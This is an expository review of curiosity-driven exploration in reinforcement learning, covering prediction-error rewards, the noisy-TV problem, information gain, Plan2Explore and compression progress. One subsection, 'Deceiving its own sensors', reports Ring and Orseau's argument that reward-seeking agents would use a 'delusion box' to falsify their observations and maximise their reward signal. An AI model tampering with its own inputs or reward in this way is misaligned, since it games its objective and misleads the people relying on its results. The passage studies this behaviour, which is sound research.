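In Super Mario Bros., the agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level with curiosity as its only reward. It dodged and killed enemies without any reward for doing so, possibly because dying early restricts it to a small, familiar part of the game. It could not get past a pit 38% of the way through the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. The agent had never seen beyond the pit, so it had no curiosity reward for getting across.

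Some of what the agent learned on the first level carried over to other levels. On the third level, which looks similar to the first, it covered an average distance of 319 with no further training. Agents that trained only on the third level covered 42 after 5 million training iterations. The second level is darker, and the agent covered only 32 there without further training. After another 1.5 million iterations of curiosity training, it covered 466, about as far as an agent trained there from scratch for 3.5 million.

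Further curiosity training on the third level instead cut the distance from 319 to 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't pass, and it could already predict everything before that point. With almost no reward left, its policy slowly deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom.

### The 2018 study of 54 environments

These results came from two games. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, August 2018) tested the same kind of reward, without any task reward, in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two versions of a 3D maze. It came out about two months before random network distillation.

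The researchers also removed the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal what the agent is supposed to do. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will achieve a high score without being rewarded for points. Without the signal, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still mostly avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

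The study compared four kinds of features. Good features are *compact* (few numbers and little irrelevant detail), *sufficient* (nothing important is missing) and *stable* (they don't change during training, which would change the reward for the same event). None of the four clearly has all three properties:

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable | Result without task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
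| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes | Poor in every environment |
| Variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images | Yes | Yes | No | No better than the two below, and somewhat unstable |
| Frozen random network | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | More points than random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Inverse model | Yes | Maybe | No | More points than random play in 75% of Atari games |

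Random features did surprisingly well. Inverse-model features beat them in only 55% of Atari games. Random features have the advantage of never changing, and Atari images may be simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters. In Super Mario Bros., however, an agent with inverse-model features, unlike one with random features, could transfer what it had learned to a level with a different colour scheme.

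Random play is easy to beat, but the curious agents failed to beat it in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Some of their behaviour in other games was impressive. When one agent controlled both paddles in Pong, its rallies became so long that the game software malfunctioned. The Super Mario agent discovered 11 levels, compared with about a third of one level the year before. Both Mario results used the same kind of reward, so much of the gain probably came from a better learning algorithm, training that lasted 100 times longer, and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel.

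The researchers suggest that curious agents score well partly because of how games are designed. Designers arrange games so that progress leads to new sights, so an agent that seeks surprises also tends to score. Surprises and points can also coincide by accident. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that a curious agent played Bowling better than agents trained directly on a simplified version of the points. This is probably because the scoreboard flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict.

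### The noisy-TV problem

Prediction error has a learnable part and a random part. Suppose a pixel has average value $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the model predicts $\hat{x}$. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{x} - x)^2] = (\hat{x} - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Learning can reduce the first term to zero, but it has no effect on $\sigma^2$. An agent with a perfect model would therefore still receive a reward wherever outcomes are random, and more random outcomes would give larger rewards. Once the agent has learned to predict everything else, it gets the most reward by staying with the strongest source of randomness it knows. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after the standard example of a television showing static.

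*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a TV that is already on from one that the agent can turn on. The intrinsic curiosity module works quite well with the first kind. The agent's actions don't affect the picture, so the module's features can leave it out, as they did with the white noise in VizDoom.

If the agent instead holds the remote control and each press brings up a random picture, the features must keep some information about the picture, because the inverse model recognises a press by detecting that the picture changed. The forward model receives the button press as input but cannot predict which picture will come up. Every press therefore produces an error, and the agent can keep pressing.

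The 2018 large-scale study tried this in its nine-room maze, where the only task reward was at the far end. Without curiosity, the agent never found it. With the curiosity and task rewards combined, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically whether the agent used random or inverse-model features, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

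Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, saw similar behaviour without adding a TV. They used the intrinsic curiosity module in randomly generated 3D mazes, where the standard actions include firing a gun. With little or no task reward, the agent learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, apparently because the effect on the image was hard to predict. When there was no task reward, curiosity made exploration considerably worse. The agent scored 72 on a measure of maze coverage, while the same learner with no reward of any kind scored 191.

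Removing the gun helped little (87 against 217). The agent now tended to stay close to walls with varied textures. Savinov and colleagues suspect that a small movement changes the view most there. The walls are not random, so the prediction error came from the limits of the model.

Their own method avoids the problem by rewarding an observation only if it is more than a set number of steps away from everything the agent remembers from the current episode. A new TV channel is one button press from the previous one, so the agent gets no reward for it. This agent scored 475 on the same measure with the gun available.

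The problem can also appear in games that have no randomness of their own. Atari researchers often use *sticky actions*, which sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose, so that it can't memorise a sequence of moves. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues changed only what their Montezuma's Revenge agent had to predict, from random features of the current frame to random features of the next one. The average score fell from 8,152 to 400, well below the score of the learner with no bonus. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across.

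The damage was small on Venture, another game with rare rewards. The agent that predicted the next frame averaged 1,712 points there, nearly as many as the agent that used random network distillation, while the learner without a bonus scored nothing.

### Prediction error and the three screens

In the room with three screens, let a white cell be 1 and a black cell 0, and suppose the untrained model predicts 0.5 for every cell. It is wrong by 0.5 in each of the 100 cells, so the first frame of any screen gives a reward of $100 \times 0.5^2 = 25$.

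On the blank screen, the error drops to 0 within a few frames. On the coin-flip screen, 0.5 is the best possible prediction, so the reward stays at 25 per frame forever. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the agent sees 200 random black or white pixels on every visit to one half of a grid world. Even the best prediction is a distance of about 7.07 from the observation, or 50 when squared, which is again 0.25 per pixel.

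The reward for each frame of the rule-driven screen also starts at 25 and falls to 0 as the model learns the sequence. Unlike a count bonus, this reward depends on what the model has learned, but it wrongly favours slower learners. An agent that finds the rule after 20 frames earns $20 \times 25 = 500$ in total, while an agent that has to see all 64 frames once to memorise them earns $64 \times 25 = 1{,}600$.

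Once the model has learned anything about the rule, the coin flips also yield more reward than the rule-driven screen, which drops below 25 per frame while the coin flips stay at 25. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching coin flips for ever has a total discounted reward of $25/(1-0.99) = 2{,}500$, more than anything else in the room.

With the features of the intrinsic curiosity module, the agent would stop getting a reward for the coin flips, but it would also stop getting one for the rule-driven screen, whether or not it had learned the rule. Like the descriptions in Never Give Up, these features would need to capture only which screen the agent picked, and the forward model can predict that perfectly from the action.

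### When prediction error works anyway

Simple prediction error can still do well in rich environments with good features. The coin-flip screen is an extreme case because the whole image is random. If only two of its cells flickered and the other 98 stayed white, it would yield 0.5 per frame. The agent would then prefer the rule-driven screen until learning had reduced the error there by 98%, from 25 to 0.5. A little noise does little harm as long as the agent can find something unfamiliar with a larger error, and a rich environment offers many such things.

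Some recent results fit this account. In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Santana, Costa and Colombini trained agents on 18 Atari games with prediction error as the only reward, and the agents outperformed earlier methods on many of the games. Keller and colleagues found in their 2026 comparison that simple prediction error excelled in Craftax, and they attribute this to a richer environment and richer features. Robotics researchers also still use prediction error. For example, the DySCOVER system in *Learning to See through Action* (2026) calculates curiosity from the errors of its vision model and its world model.

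Rewarding prediction errors works only if the features leave out most of the noise but keep what matters, and if the agent can't produce large random changes at will. There must also be something new within reach, or the agent ends up like the Super Mario agent on the third level. If the goal is a high score, the game also has to give points for discovery, as most games do, though Ice Hockey apparently doesn't.

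The size of the error is also a poor guide to importance. A large flickering wall can produce far more error than a small key, even if the key opens the only door. Better features can reduce this mismatch, but the designer has to choose them without knowing everything the agent will meet. The agent can't correct a bad choice from the reward alone, because an error of 25 produces the same reward whether it comes from coin flips or from a rule the model hasn't learned yet.

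## Rewarding information gain

An agent can also reward changes in its own beliefs. Suppose it doesn't know the rules of its world. It holds a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every set of rules $\theta$ it considers possible, and it updates this belief with Bayes' rule after each observation. The *information gain* of an observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one:

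$$r_{\text{int}} = D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) = \sum_\theta p_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta)}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta)}$$

The gain is zero if the observation leaves the belief unchanged. Its unit is the *nat* when the logarithm is natural, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

The agent can also calculate the expected gain from an action before taking it. This is its total uncertainty about the next observation, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rules. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, its total uncertainty about the first flip is 0.693 nats. It already knows the rules, so all of that uncertainty would remain and the expected gain is zero. If the coin instead has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the total uncertainty is again 0.693 nats. Knowing which coin it had would remove all of it, so the expected gain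 is 0.693 nats. The first flip is equally hard to predict in both cases, but the agent learns something only from the second coin.

### A coin of unknown bias

Most cases lie between these two. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability $\theta$, and the agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After one head, it considers $\theta = 0.9$ nine times as likely as $\theta = 0.1$. The gain from this flip is $\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.193$ nats, and a tail would have given the same gain.

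After $n$ flips, the agent's belief is roughly a bell curve with variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. One more flip moves its centre by about $1/n$ times the gap between the outcome and $\theta$, so the average squared shift is $\theta(1-\theta)/n^2$. The divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared shift divided by twice the variance:

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{\theta(1-\theta)/n^2}{2\,\theta(1-\theta)/n} = \frac{1}{2n}$$

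The hundredth flip therefore yields about 0.005 nats and the ten-thousandth about 0.00005. All 10,000 together yield about 4.2 nats. If the coin is fair, the last flip is as unpredictable as the first, and a prediction-error reward would still be 0.25 per flip.

This reward may fade too fast. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove that, like the $\beta/N$ count bonus, it can let the agent drop the best action after a few unlucky trials and never try it again. To fix this, they take the square root of the information gain.

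### Learning the rules and learning the present state

An observation can also give the agent information about the *present state* of the world, which is a different quantity from information about how the world works. A card player who turns over the top card of a shuffled 52-card deck gains $\ln 52 = 3.95$ nats of information about which card it is, but none about how decks of cards work.

A Dreamer-type world model routinely calculates this second quantity. The divergence between its code probabilities before and after it processes an image measures how much the image changed its estimate of the present state. The calculation doesn't change the network's weights, which store what the model has learned about the rules. On the coin-flip screen, a model that encoded every cell would show a divergence of 100 bits per frame forever, so an agent rewarded for this divergence would have the noisy-TV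 problem again.

The two are easy to confuse because both measure the divergence between the belief before an observation and the belief after it. *DREAMer-VXS* (Chakraborty, 2025) trains a world model for ground vehicles by minimising the latent-state divergence, and reuses the model's learning signal as a curiosity reward. A reward like this is closer to prediction error than to information gain about the rules.

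*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) similarly rewards a language model for retrieving text that makes it less uncertain about the answer to a question. The answer is a particular hidden fact, like the face-down card. This reward measures the fall in uncertainty, so it can be negative if a misleading document leaves the model less sure than before, whereas a divergence measures the size of the change in belief and is never negative.

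### VIME

An exact belief over all the weights of a neural network is usually impossible to compute. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates it with a *Bayesian neural network*, in which every weight has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. After each step, it calculates how these means and standard deviations would change if the network trained on that step, then adds up the divergences between each weight's old and new distributions.

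If a weight's mean moves by $\Delta$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ doesn't change, the weight adds $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ to the total information gain. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.5 nats when $\sigma = 0.1$, but only 0.005 nats when $\sigma = 1$. The same shift therefore adds more to the reward when the agent was more certain of the weight's value. The method then divides the total by a typical recent value, so the reward depends on how much a step taught the agent compared with recent steps.

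Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on three simulated control tasks that rewarded only success, such as getting a car out of a valley. A learner that explored by adding random noise to its actions almost never succeeded. Rewarding the prediction error of a Bayesian network didn't work well either, but VIME reached the goal in most cases. VIME also made progress on a harder task, in which a two-link swimming robot had to collect apples and avoid bombs. The robot learned to move in a coordinated way before it received any task reward.

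These tests used small networks and described each state with at most 33 numbers. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* notes that such methods have strong theoretical guarantees but need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to images. Houthooft and colleagues also showed that, when beliefs are exact, compression progress is the same divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

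Training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree takes less computation. The predictors, together called an *ensemble*, start from different random weights and see the data in different orders or see different samples of it. Predictors trained on squared error learn the average outcome, so they come to agree on the average of pure noise even though none of them can predict the next outcome.

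The table shows five predictors' estimates of the chance that one cell will be white. For the coin-flip screen, each predictor trained on its own sample of frames.

| Situation | Five predictions | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip screen, 10 frames each | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.025 |
| Coin-flip screen, 1,000 frames each | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.00025 |
| Rule-driven screen, members have different guesses about the rule | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3 |
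| Rule-driven screen, all members have learned the rule | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

On the coin-flip screen, the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of frames, while the squared prediction error stays at 0.25. On the rule-driven screen, the variance is large while the members predict different next frames, and it disappears once they have learned the rule.

However, the ensemble's members can agree even when there is more to learn. If the rule is too hard for all five, each will treat the third screen as random and predict 0.5. Their disagreement is then zero, and the agent leaves without having learned the rule.

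The variance also approximates information gain only if the noise is assumed to be equally strong everywhere. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption and starts from the formula for expected gain, which is total uncertainty minus the uncertainty due to noise. Because the second term is then constant, only the spread of the members' predictions matters. As a result, the agent is rewarded for learning the average outcome but not for learning how much outcomes vary around it.

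Latyshev and Panov classify ensemble disagreement as a measure of the model's current uncertainty and VIME as a measure of the knowledge the model has gained. In practice, VIME needs a real outcome to score a step, while an ensemble can also score imagined steps.

### Plan2Explore

Sekar and colleagues built their agent, Plan2Explore, around this advantage. With most earlier curiosity methods, a state was no longer new by the time the agent returned to it for the reward. Plan2Explore instead looks for states where it expects its predictors to disagree:

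1. It trains a Dreamer-type world model on all its experience so far. It also trains five small networks to predict, from the latent state and the action, 1,024 numbers that describe the next image.
2. It trains an exploration policy on imagined trajectories, where the reward for each step is the variance of the five predictions.
3. It follows this policy in the real environment, adds the new experience to its store and returns to the first step.
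4. When a task arrives, it labels the stored experience with the task's rewards, learns to predict these rewards, and trains a new policy in imagination.

The last step can be *zero-shot*, with no further contact with the environment, or *few-shot*, with a small amount of practice on the task.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated body-control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The agent saw only camera images. After 3.5 million steps of exploration without a task, it averaged 564 zero-shot. A version that rewarded the world model's training loss, which includes the latent-state divergence, averaged 489. Random exploration averaged 342, and a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward throughout averaged 695.

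Sekar and colleagues say Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer, which seems generous for the zero-shot results. Plan2Explore beat the training-loss reward on average, but on only 12 of the 20 tasks, and about half of its average lead came from one task, swinging up a pendulum (793 against 57).

The few-shot results were stronger. After a million steps of exploration and 150,000 steps of practice, Plan2Explore averaged 644 on eight tasks, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that had trained on each task for all 1.15 million steps. A version that could plan only one step beyond its stored experience averaged 259, so planning several steps ahead raised the score substantially.

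Plan2Explore's advantage was clearest when the task changed. Data from a Dreamer agent that had learned to make a simulated cheetah run forward was no more useful than data from random exploration for learning to run backward or to flip forward or backward. Plan2Explore did well at all four tasks. *Plan2Explore* (Rybkin, Hafner and Pathak, 2020) reports that the agent jumped, ran and flipped while exploring, whereas random exploration stayed close to the starting position.

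A 2026 theoretical analysis by Kandemir and Çelikok helps explain why this matters. It compares information gain with Bayes-UCBVI, which tracks only the uncertainty that affects the value of the current task. If the task never changes, information gain brings no advantage, even with the square root. But if an adversary sees the agent's data before choosing each new task, the total loss of Bayes-UCBVI can grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts, while that of the corrected information-gain agent grows only with the square root of that number. The proofs cover small worlds with a finite list of states, so they guarantee nothing for agents that learn from images. Still, like the cheetah experiment, they suggest that learning about everything helps mainly when it isn't yet known what the agent will need.

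### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed the first theoretical agent that pursues information gain with perfect reasoning and unlimited computation. The agent's only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. It draws on Solomonoff induction, an idealised learning method that considers every computer program that could be producing the observations and gives shorter programs more weight.

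The 2011 agent was designed for worlds without randomness. It tries to rule out as many programs as possible, and a noisy screen rules out a great many, so the agent could watch one forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by maximising expected information gain. Following the definition given by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, the value of a plan is

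$$V = \sum_\nu w_\nu \sum_e \nu(e)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\nu$ is a possible environment, $w_\nu$ is the agent's current belief in it, and $e$ is a sequence of observations that might follow from the plan. The probability of the sequence in environment $\nu$ is $\nu(e)$, and $\xi(e)$ is the average of these probabilities, weighted by belief. If every environment the agent still considers possible gives the same probability to each sequence of coin flips, then $\nu(e) = \xi(e)$, so the logarithm is zero and watching the flips has no value.

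Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. According to Leike and Hutter, an ordinary Bayesian agent generally learns to predict only the consequences of the actions it takes. The knowledge-seeking agent also avoids inescapable traps. A trap that always looked the same would be easy to predict but would offer nothing more to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that such an agent never has to weigh exploration against collecting rewards, because its only goal is to explore.

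Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines this kind of exploration with a task. As Leike and Hutter describe it, the agent explores for a while whenever the best available information gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. The threshold falls over time, but the share of steps spent exploring shrinks toward zero, and the agent's average performance approaches the best possible.

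#### Deceiving its own sensors

A capable agent might find it easier to change its observations than to change the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this with an imaginary *delusion box* that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They argue that an agent seeking reward would set its reward signal to the maximum, one seeking a goal would make it look as if it had reached the goal, and one seeking correct predictions would feed itself predictable observations.

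A knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to keep using the box, because it already knows what it told the box to show. Orseau said in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment".

Ring and Orseau's arguments are partly informal and concern the 2011 agent, but their reasoning also applies to the later formula. Once the agent knows how the box works, every environment it considers possible gives its chosen observation the same probability, so the information gain is zero. A practical agent is less well protected because its reward is based on an estimate of that gain. An input that merely made the models in an ensemble disagree would produce as much reward as a real discovery.

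#### Why nobody can build one exactly

No computer can run the ideal agent, because no program can calculate the predictions of Solomonoff induction. Suppose one could, for any sequence of zeros and ones. A second program could then use those predictions to always output the digit predicted to be less likely. Its output would be a computable sequence, so Solomonoff induction should eventually learn to predict it, but the predictions would never improve because the second program always goes against them.

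Leike and Hutter proved that an algorithm can still approximate the agent, but only weakly. The algorithm keeps revising its choice of action until it settles on one as close to the best as required, but nobody can tell when it has settled. The problem arises because the agent considers every computable environment. The agent can also be defined over a short list of environments, and Orseau and colleagues ran small experiments with it.

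### Trivial facts count in full

Information gain doesn't distinguish between an important rule and a trivial fact. Suppose the agent in the room with three screens doesn't know how often each of the 100 cells on the coin-flip screen is white, so that each cell is a coin of unknown bias. The first frame yields 19.3 nats, the hundredth about 0.5, and the first 100 frames roughly 190 in total. Now suppose the agent knows that one of 1,024 equally likely rules produces the third screen. Finding the right one yields $\ln 1{,}024 = 6.9$ nats. The agent therefore gets over 25 times as much reward for learning that 100 coins are fair as for discovering the rule.

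The preference does little harm in this room, because the reward for the coin flips drops below 6.9 nats per frame within ten frames and the agent can then turn to the third screen. But trivial facts may be practically unlimited. A fourth screen could show a huge archive of numbered pictures, each a fixed pattern of random cells. Every new picture earns the agent 100 bits, or 69 nats, because it now knows what it would see if it looked that picture up again. An agent with a limited lifetime might never get to the rule.

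The result also depends on which rules the agent considers possible. If it treats every cell as a separate coin, it will lose interest in the third screen without considering that the cells might follow a rule.

Kandemir and Çelikok prove that curiosity about details can reduce the reward an agent earns. Their agent groups the world's states into a few categories and is curious about which individual states belong to each. It prefers an action that leads to many different observations, even if another action earns more reward. If the world has more than about twice as many states as the agent has attempts, the lost reward can grow in proportion to the number of attempts.

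## Rewarding learning progress and compression progress

*Learning progress* is the fall in prediction error that results from learning. The agent tests its model on some data, trains the model, and tests it again on the same data:

$$r_{\text{int}} = e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}$$

In the room with three screens, the squared error on the coin flips stays at 25 per frame however long the model trains, so an agent rewarded for reducing its error earns nothing there. On the rule-driven screen, the error falls from 25 to 0. If the agent always tests its model on the same frames, its rewards add up to 25, whether it learns quickly or slowly. With a prediction-error reward, the slower learner earned more than three times as much as the faster one.

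Information gain also measures learning, but it counts every change in the agent's beliefs, while learning progress counts only changes that improve its predictions. If an agent already predicts a 0.5 chance of heads for each of 100 coins, finding out that they are all fair yields about 190 nats of information gain but no learning progress, because its predictions don't change.

### Compression progress

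Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed measuring the improvement in bits. The agent stores everything it has observed and done, and a learning algorithm keeps looking for shorter ways to encode this history. The reward is the number of bits saved. Let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits needed to store a model $p$ together with everything in the history $h$ that the model fails to predict. When the model improves from $p_{\text{old}}$ to $p_{\text{new}}$, the *compression progress* is

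$$r_{\text{int}} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Both models have to encode the same history. Otherwise a new frame would look like a loss, because a longer history takes more bits.

Suppose the agent has watched 1,000 frames of the rule-driven screen, and that a program for the hidden rule takes 300 bits.

| What the model has found | What it stores | Total bits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
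| Nothing | Every cell of every frame | 100,000 | None |
| The 64-frame cycle | The first 64 frames and an instruction to repeat them | About 6,400 | About 93,600 |
| The rule | The first frame and the program | About 400 | About 6,000 |

Each of these discoveries is an abstraction, a description that keeps a few features of many situations and ignores the rest. The cycle keeps a frame's place in the sequence and ignores which repetition it belongs to. The rule keeps only how each frame leads to the next. The agent earns each reward once, because afterwards it can already predict new frames and saves no more bits on them. If it finds the rule without noticing the cycle first, it earns the full 99,600-bit reward in one step.

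Memorising coin flips brings no reward, because the model's own length counts towards the total. A model that memorised 1,000 coin-flip frames would move 100,000 bits from the history into the model, leaving the total unchanged. The archive of numbered random pictures, which could occupy an agent seeking information gain for a lifetime, also becomes less rewarding. An agent rewarded for compression progress needs 100 bits to store a picture whether or not it has learned the picture's number. It saves bits only if the same picture appears again and it can store the number instead of a second copy.

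Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes abstraction as a typical by-product of compression. For example, a network that has encoded many faces can save space by storing a prototype and recording how each new face differs from it. He calls an unusually large saving a discovery. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, can be written as a short program, but it shortens the record of many falling objects.

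Oddly, though, the reward is larger when more unexplained data has piled up. An agent that notices the cycle after 128 frames saves only 6,400 bits, compared with 93,600 after 1,000 frames. If it finds the rule after 20 frames, it saves just 1,600. Discounting makes waiting less worthwhile, and an agent whose model trains continuously can't wait at all. But between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber built a system that could decide for itself when to learn, and an agent like that might gain by leaving its data unexplained for a while.

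The reward also depends on which regularities the learning algorithm can find. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of $\pi$. A short program computes every digit, but a learner that only gathers statistics on recent digits can't predict the next one better than chance. Similarly, a model that tracks only how often each cell is white couldn't compress the rule-driven screen, so the agent would find it as boring as the coin flips. This is partly intentional, since an agent shouldn't spend time on something it can't learn, but it means that a better learning algorithm changes what the agent finds interesting.

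### Measuring progress in practice

An agent can't re-encode its whole history after every step. The alternative that needs the least computation is to test the model on only the latest frame, train it on that frame, and test it again. This brings back the noisy-TV problem. Suppose each training step moves every prediction a tenth of the way towards the colour that appeared. On the first coin-flip frame, the squared error falls by 19%, from 25 to 20.25, and the agent receives the difference, 4.75, as its reward. The next frame is random again, so the model is no better at predicting it, but training on that frame earns the agent about 5 more, and this can go on forever.

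Schmidhuber's 1991 work included a way to avoid this problem. A second network learned to predict how training would change the first network's output, and the reward was the size of the predicted change. On random data, some changes push the output up and others push it down, so the second network learns to predict a change of about zero, and the reward is close to zero too.

In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner took a different approach, called *intelligent adaptive curiosity*. Their method divides the robot's possible situations and actions into regions, and splits a region once it has collected many examples there. It keeps a record of prediction errors for each region, and compares the recent average with the average from some time before:

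$$\text{progress in region} = \bar{e}_{\text{earlier}} - \bar{e}_{\text{recent}}$$

The robot usually chooses an action from the region with the most progress. On the coin-flip screen, the two averages would be about the same, so the robot would measure little progress there and usually choose actions from other regions.

They tested this on a Sony AIBO, a dog-shaped robot, which they put on a baby's play mat with several toys. It could turn its head, bite, and hit things with a paw. At first it moved more or less at random. It then concentrated on one kind of movement at a time, regardless of what was in front of it. Eventually it mostly bit the toys it could bite and hit the ones it could hit. The robot followed this order because it moved on whenever its predictions stopped improving, not because anyone had programmed it.

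Oudeyer and his colleagues criticised earlier methods for comparing errors just before and after a single experience, which makes the methods sensitive to chance. Schmidhuber replied that the changes cancel out on random data. Both are partly right. The changes cancel out if the agent averages the changes in its predictions, as in the 1991 design, but not if it measures the error on the frame it has just trained on.

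Schmidhuber also pointed out that the robot looks only one step ahead, so it chooses a small reward now over many large ones later. Dividing the world into regions can also make the robot appear to learn when it hasn't. If one region contains both the coin-flip screen and the blank screen, and the robot watches coin flips for a while before turning to the blank screen, its average error in the region falls from 25 to 0, although it has learned nothing. The method depends on splitting such regions before this happens.

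### Curiosity-Critic

*Curiosity-Critic* (April 2026) starts from a broader measure: the total fall in error, after each training step, over everything the agent has visited so far. Calculating this directly would take more computation as the history grew, but the sum over a whole run simplifies. Suppose the error on one transition, a move from one state to the next, is 10 when the agent visits it, and later falls to 7, then 4, then 1. The three improvements of 3 add up to 9, which is the first error minus the last. Without discounting, the agent therefore earns the same total if it receives, at each visit, the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training.

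The agent doesn't know the final error, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates it:

$$r_{\text{int}} = e_{\text{now}} - \hat{e}_{\text{final}}$$

Here $e_{\text{now}}$ is the current world model's error on the transition, and $\hat{e}_{\text{final}}$ is the critic's estimate of the error that will remain. After each update to the world model, the critic trains on the error that remains. It should learn faster than the world model because it only has to predict the size of the error, not what the agent will observe.

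In the room with three screens, a perfect critic would subtract 25 on the coin-flip screen and 0 on the rule-driven one. The agent would earn nothing from the coin flips, but would earn 25 per frame from the rule-driven screen until it started to learn the sequence. This fixes the noisy-TV problem, but slow learners still earn more on the rule-driven screen, where the reward still equals the prediction error. The agent would also earn the reward again if it forgot the sequence and relearned it.

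Bhaskara and Wang, who designed the method, tested it in a 30-by-30 grid world where the cells in one half show random pixels. Each of the 450 cells in the other half always shows the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels, and neighbouring cells show shifted copies of each other's patterns, so learning one helps with the next. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and takes 35,000 steps. The table shows its final error on the 450 learnable cells, averaged over five runs, and how much of the last 5,000 steps it spent among them.

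| Exploration method | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.114 | About 0% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Random movement | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.736 | 95.3% |

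By step 400, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level, long before the world model had learned the patterns. The error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps with Curiosity-Critic and after 21,700 with random network distillation. When random network distillation received the pixels instead of the agent's position, it drew the agent to the random cells, and the final error was 6.842.

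One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random. It measured the fall in error on the observation the model had just trained on, so this result isn't evidence against the 1991 design, which averages out random changes. Random movement is also unusually effective here because the learnable half is right next to the starting point and has no obstacles.

Time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the results either. A simpler version of Curiosity-Critic, which kept a separate estimate for each cell instead of using a network, spent only 32.0% of the last 5,000 steps there but still reached an error of 1.912. The experiment shows that subtracting a learned estimate of the noise can work, but it tested this in only one small world. It didn't include ensemble disagreement, which also deals with noise but requires several models. Nobody has yet shown how well the critic works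 with complex images.

### Predicting future progress

These rewards measure progress after the agent has learned, but to choose what to do next, the agent needs to know where it will make progress. Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach it this. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent in a world of red and blue boxes, where each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and each blue box contains noise. The agent only needs to learn to open the next red box, because it can expect progress from an unopened red box if previous ones led to progress.

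*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) lists several reasons why compression progress is hard to predict. What the agent can learn from something changes as its model improves. Measuring the true progress may take a whole training run. And if the model trains on many examples at once, it is hard to tell which of them helped.

They asked whether the history of progress on some data is enough to predict future progress. Imagine that the agent tries models in order of increasing complexity. The last improvement came from a model of $m$ bits, and it has since tried models of up to $t$ bits without finding anything better. If the data come from a random string or the output of a random program, the probability of any further improvement is roughly

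$$2^{-(t-m)}$$

This leaves out a factor that grows much more slowly than the exponential. Each extra bit of complexity without an improvement therefore halves the chance of another improvement, and ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The chance depends mainly on how recently the agent made progress and very little on the size of the last improvement, which many existing methods rely on.

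Expected future progress is larger for the output of a random program than for a random string, because short programs are more likely to produce data with hidden regularities. If long-running programs are also much less likely, the theory predicts almost no further progress.

The theory covers computations far too long for any real computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems. They ran about 120 million, 34 million and 2.3 billion programs, each for at most 100,000 steps. In all three systems, average future progress fell as the time since the last improvement grew.

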